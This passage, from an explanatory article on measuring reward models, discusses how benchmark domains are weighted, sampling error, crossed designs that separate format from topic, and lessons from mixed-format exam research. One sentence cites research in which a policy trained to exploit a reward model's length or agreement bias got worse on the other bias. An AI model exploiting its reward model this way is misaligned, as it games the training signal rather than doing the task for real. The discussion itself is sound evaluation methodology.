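| Precise instructions | 160 | 16.7% | 8.6% | +24.7 |
| Ties | 102 | 16.7% | 5.5% | −2.1 |
| Overall lead | 1,865 | +2.8 | −2.6 | |

Gemini is ahead in only two domains, both small, but its lead in them is large. These scores are old, so they don't show which current model is better. The choice of weights doesn't always change which model comes first. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the same table under both schemes, with 84.1 and 88.7.

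Neither scheme is neutral, because the number of prompts in a domain partly reflects how many survived filtering, and the effect of equal weights depends on how the designers drew the boundaries between domains. If they had split Safety into two domains, Safety would count almost twice as much under equal weights.

Exam boards choose weights deliberately. *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* (Wang, Drasgow and Liu, 2016) reports that on one Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which US high-school students take for college credit, the College Board multiplies the multiple-choice score by 1.125 and the written score by 2.75. A developer can likewise choose weights that match the intended use. For a mathematics tutor, the weights might be 60% Math, 20% Precise instructions and 20% Factuality, which would give Gemini a score of 81.4 and QRM a score of 65.1.

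### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the prompts it could have included. For a pass rate p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 102 items has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Ties has 102 prompts, and seven of the 21 models in Malik and colleagues' main table scored between 80.9 and 83.7 on it, so their order could easily be due to chance. The margin is only approximate for Ties, because its score combines two checks. For a score of 80% on the 495 Focus prompts, the margin would be 3.5 points.

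Weighting the domains equally makes the small ones a large source of noise. By the same formula, Gemini's overall score has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 if every prompt counted equally. Ties and Precise instructions have 14% of the prompts but contribute two thirds of the variance in the official average. Gemini leads QRM by 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error of about 3.1 points for that difference if the two results are independent.

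Two models' scores on the same test are not independent, because both models judged the same prompts. A tester with item-by-item results can set aside the items on which the models agree and look at the rest. Suppose model A passes 82 of 102 items and model B passes 90. If B passes everything that A does and eight more, luck is an unlikely explanation, since two equally good models would split eight disagreements that unevenly less than 1% of the time. If they disagree on 24 items and B passes 16 of them, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

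Counting related items as independent makes a test look more precise than it is. RM-Bench's data table lists 129 chat prompts, which make 1,161 comparisons. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be 2.3 points if all the comparisons were independent and 6.9 points if each prompt supplied only one independent result. The true margin is between the two, because the nine comparisons for each prompt reuse the same six scores.

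### Separating format from topic and label source

If format, topic and label source all change between two parts of a test, any of them could explain a low score on one part. Land and Bikel call reward models' weaker results on multiple-choice mathematics "format-specific specialization", but the topic or label source could also be the cause.

A crossed design separates such causes by putting the same content into every format. RMGAP does this for pairs and sets of four. The table shows the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in each domain.

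| Domain | Pairs | Sets of four | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.1 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| Writing | 67.7 | 45.2 | 22.5 |
| Reasoning | 65.9 | 42.0 | 23.9 |
| Safety | 73.2 | 53.4 | 19.9 |

If RMGAP had tested chat only with pairs and reasoning only with sets of four, the model would have scored 73% on chat and 42% on reasoning, and it would have seemed very poor at reasoning. The full table shows that most of that 31-point gap comes from the format. Reasoning is harder for the model in both formats, by 7 points on pairs and 14 on sets of four, so the size of the topic effect also depends on the format.

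RMGAP also varies how a judge answers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on pairs ranged from 43.8% to 66.8% across four answering methods. The content stayed the same, so it can't explain the spread.

To find out why reward models do worse on multiple-choice mathematics, a tester could present each problem in three formats, as a pair of full solutions, as four full solutions and as four bare answers. The wrong options in the audit's multiple-choice mathematics items come from errors that open models made, so the solutions behind those errors may already exist and could serve as the rejected responses. If accuracy fell only on the bare answers, their brevity would be the likely cause. If accuracy was low in all three formats, the model would be weak at mathematics. Adding general-knowledge questions would show whether format has the same effect on other topics.

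Testing the effect of label source requires a separate comparison in which testers relabel the same responses, as Wen and colleagues did when they replaced CheemsBench's human labels with GPT-4o's. Three formats, two topics and two label sources make 12 combinations. Reusing the same questions keeps the test to a practical size, because every comparison is then between results on matched items.

The mix of formats also affects how hard a test appears. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write exam questions in several formats and had a panel of at least ten models answer them. They kept 14,893 of the 16,669 questions after removing faulty ones. They kept 94% of single-answer multiple-choice questions, 85% of open-ended questions, 80% of multiple-choice questions with several right answers, and 76% of questions that required a structured answer.

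Difficulty was measured as the share of the panel that answered correctly, using only questions that a program could mark. This excluded the roughly 22% of answers to the surviving questions that needed a language model to mark them. The difficulty figures therefore include less of the work of question writers who favour open-ended questions.

The mix of formats alone can change a score. Suppose, as an invented example, that models get 85% of single-answer questions right and 60% of those with several answers. Their average score would be 80% on a test with 80% single-answer questions and 72.5% on a test split evenly between the two kinds, even though neither kind of question is harder in the second test. Zheng and colleagues didn't hold the content fixed while changing the format, so they can't say how large this effect was in their data. They recommend reporting the mix of formats and the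 share of answers that a language model graded, alongside several measures of quality.

A test can also look hard because its questions are faulty. In the same study, writers who had more questions rejected tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (correlation −0.62). With only six writers, that correlation is compatible with no relationship.

### Does format measure a separate skill?

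Exam designers mix formats to cover a broader set of skills than one format can, according to *Efficiency Analysis of Item Response Theory Kernel Equating for Mixed-Format Tests*. Whether they succeed is an old question in educational research, which mostly compares multiple-choice questions with written answers. If both measure the same skill, students should rank the same way on each, apart from measurement error. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between the two parts:

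adjusted correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one part × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't due to measurement error. With an observed correlation of 0.64 and reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.70, the adjusted correlation is 0.81. A value near 1 means the two parts measure nearly the same thing.

Wang and colleagues studied ten AP tests, most of them with data from 20,000 students. The adjusted correlations ran from 0.77 for English Literature to 0.96 for Physics B. They then fitted a bi-factor model, in which a student's result on an item depends on a general ability and on a second ability that matters only for that format. For a multiple-choice item,

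P(correct) = g + (1 − g) × Φ(a × general ability + m × multiple-choice ability − d)

Here g is the chance of guessing correctly, d is the difficulty, a and m measure how strongly the item depends on each ability, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Written answers have their own second ability, and the model assumes all three abilities are uncorrelated.

To see what is lost by ignoring format, the researchers simulated 10,000 students at a time from the fitted model, assigned each a true grade from 1 to 5, and checked how often each of two scoring methods recovered it.

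| Test | Adjusted correlation | Right grade, one ability | Right grade, bi-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Literature, 2010 | 0.78 | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| English Language, 2009 | 0.81 | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| European History, 2009 | 0.92 | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Physics B, 2008 | 0.96 | 76.7% | 77.1% |

The paper reports gains of 0.33 to 4.65 points, with the largest on the tests whose two parts correlated least. The simulation favours the bi-factor method, because the simulated students came from a bi-factor model. One of the ten gains is also doubtful, because the paper lists a gain of 0.85 points for World History in 2008 next to accuracies that show a loss of that size. Even so, treating two very different formats as one skill never lowered accuracy by as much as five points.

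In *Mixed-Format Tests*, a collection edited by Kolen and Lee (2018), Lee and three co-authors review other research on whether the two formats measure the same thing and conclude that the evidence is mixed. Another study in the collection found adjusted correlations of about 0.80 for English and above 0.95 for Chemistry. It also used two statistical methods to count the separate skills in each exam, and they gave different results.

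A reward model never writes an answer on these benchmarks, so the exam findings don't apply directly. The closest parallel is the contrast between full responses and bare options. The audit's differences of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations are consistent with a modest separate skill, but they may come from topic instead.

### Why exam methods need more test-takers

Exam researchers can estimate a separate ability for each format because they have thousands of students. Wang and colleagues' model had 362 item parameters for one European History exam. In Kolen and Lee's collection, the study that counted separate skills treats 500 students as a small sample and 1,000 as slightly above the minimum. By comparison, RMGAP has only 24 combinations of model and judging method, and many of them are related to one another.

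With 24 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.80 between two formats would have a 95% range of about 0.59 to 0.91. That range covers most of the span between the values for English Literature and Physics B. With 20,000 students, the range would be 0.795 to 0.805. Land and Bikel could fit curves to thousands of items with 114 models only because they assumed a single ability for all formats when they estimated the curves.

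Equating, which adjusts scores on two versions of an exam so that they are interchangeable, has the same problem. A common method matches scores that have the same percentile rank. In a simulation by Shichao Wang and Huan Liu in Kolen and Lee's collection, this method required about 3,000 students to keep the typical error below half a point. With 500, the error exceeded one point. If the group taking one version was stronger by just 0.05 standard deviations, even 8,000 students weren't enough.

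That last difficulty doesn't arise with reward models, since every model can be scored on every item. But *Reading Comprehension Tests for Children* explains that strict equating also requires both versions of a test to have the same content and specifications, including formats. Pairs and sets of four differ in format, so their scores can't be strictly equated, no matter how many models are scored on both.

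Shared items can help link two exams, but they have to represent the whole exam. Kim and colleagues tested four ways to link mixed-format exams. Linking through multiple-choice items alone, or adding written items without marking them again, caused much larger bias than the two best designs. By analogy, two reward model benchmarks that share only pairs may be hard to compare on their sets of four.

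A crossed design suits reward models better. It compares one model's results on the same content in different formats, so a tester can use it on a single model, and its precision depends on the number of items.

### When to use one score and when to use a profile

An average gives developers the single ranking they need to choose one reward model. RewardBench 2's average predicted the results of best-of-16 selection well. An average is also more precise than its parts. For a leading model, its margin of error is about 2 points, compared with 8 for Ties alone. Using an average also reduces the temptation to explain differences that are only noise. If a tester compares two equally good models on eight independent subscores at the 5% significance level, there is a 34% chance that at least one difference will look real.

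A single score is useful for comparing many models broadly or checking whether a new version has improved, as long as the weights match the intended use. It works best when the parts of the test rank models in a similar order, because combining them then loses little information. According to Kolen and Lee's collection, most large exam programs that mix formats rely mainly on a combined score, although reporting separate scores can make sense when the formats test substantially different content.

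A profile of separate scores is better than an average for deciding what to fix. Gemini and QRM differ by only 2.8 points overall but by 25 points on precise instructions, and a developer can't tell from the average which model needs more training on such instructions. Li and colleagues likewise argue that separate scores are more useful than overall accuracy for choosing an LLM judge, since a judge can be weak overall but among the best at detecting omissions.

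A profile also lets a developer set a minimum score in one category, such as 90% on Safety, and choose the model with the best average among those that pass. QRM would pass with 95.8%, while Gemini would fail with 88.1%, although its margin of error is 3 points, so it could have passed on a different sample of prompts.

Separate rows in a profile can share a cause. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which a policy trained to exploit only a reward model's length bias, or only its bias towards agreement, also became worse on the other. A developer who treated these as unrelated faults might correct one without checking whether the other changed.

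The main drawback of a profile is that it needs many more items than a single score. Measuring one pass rate of about 80% to within 3 points takes roughly 680 items, so measuring eight of them that precisely takes about 5,500.
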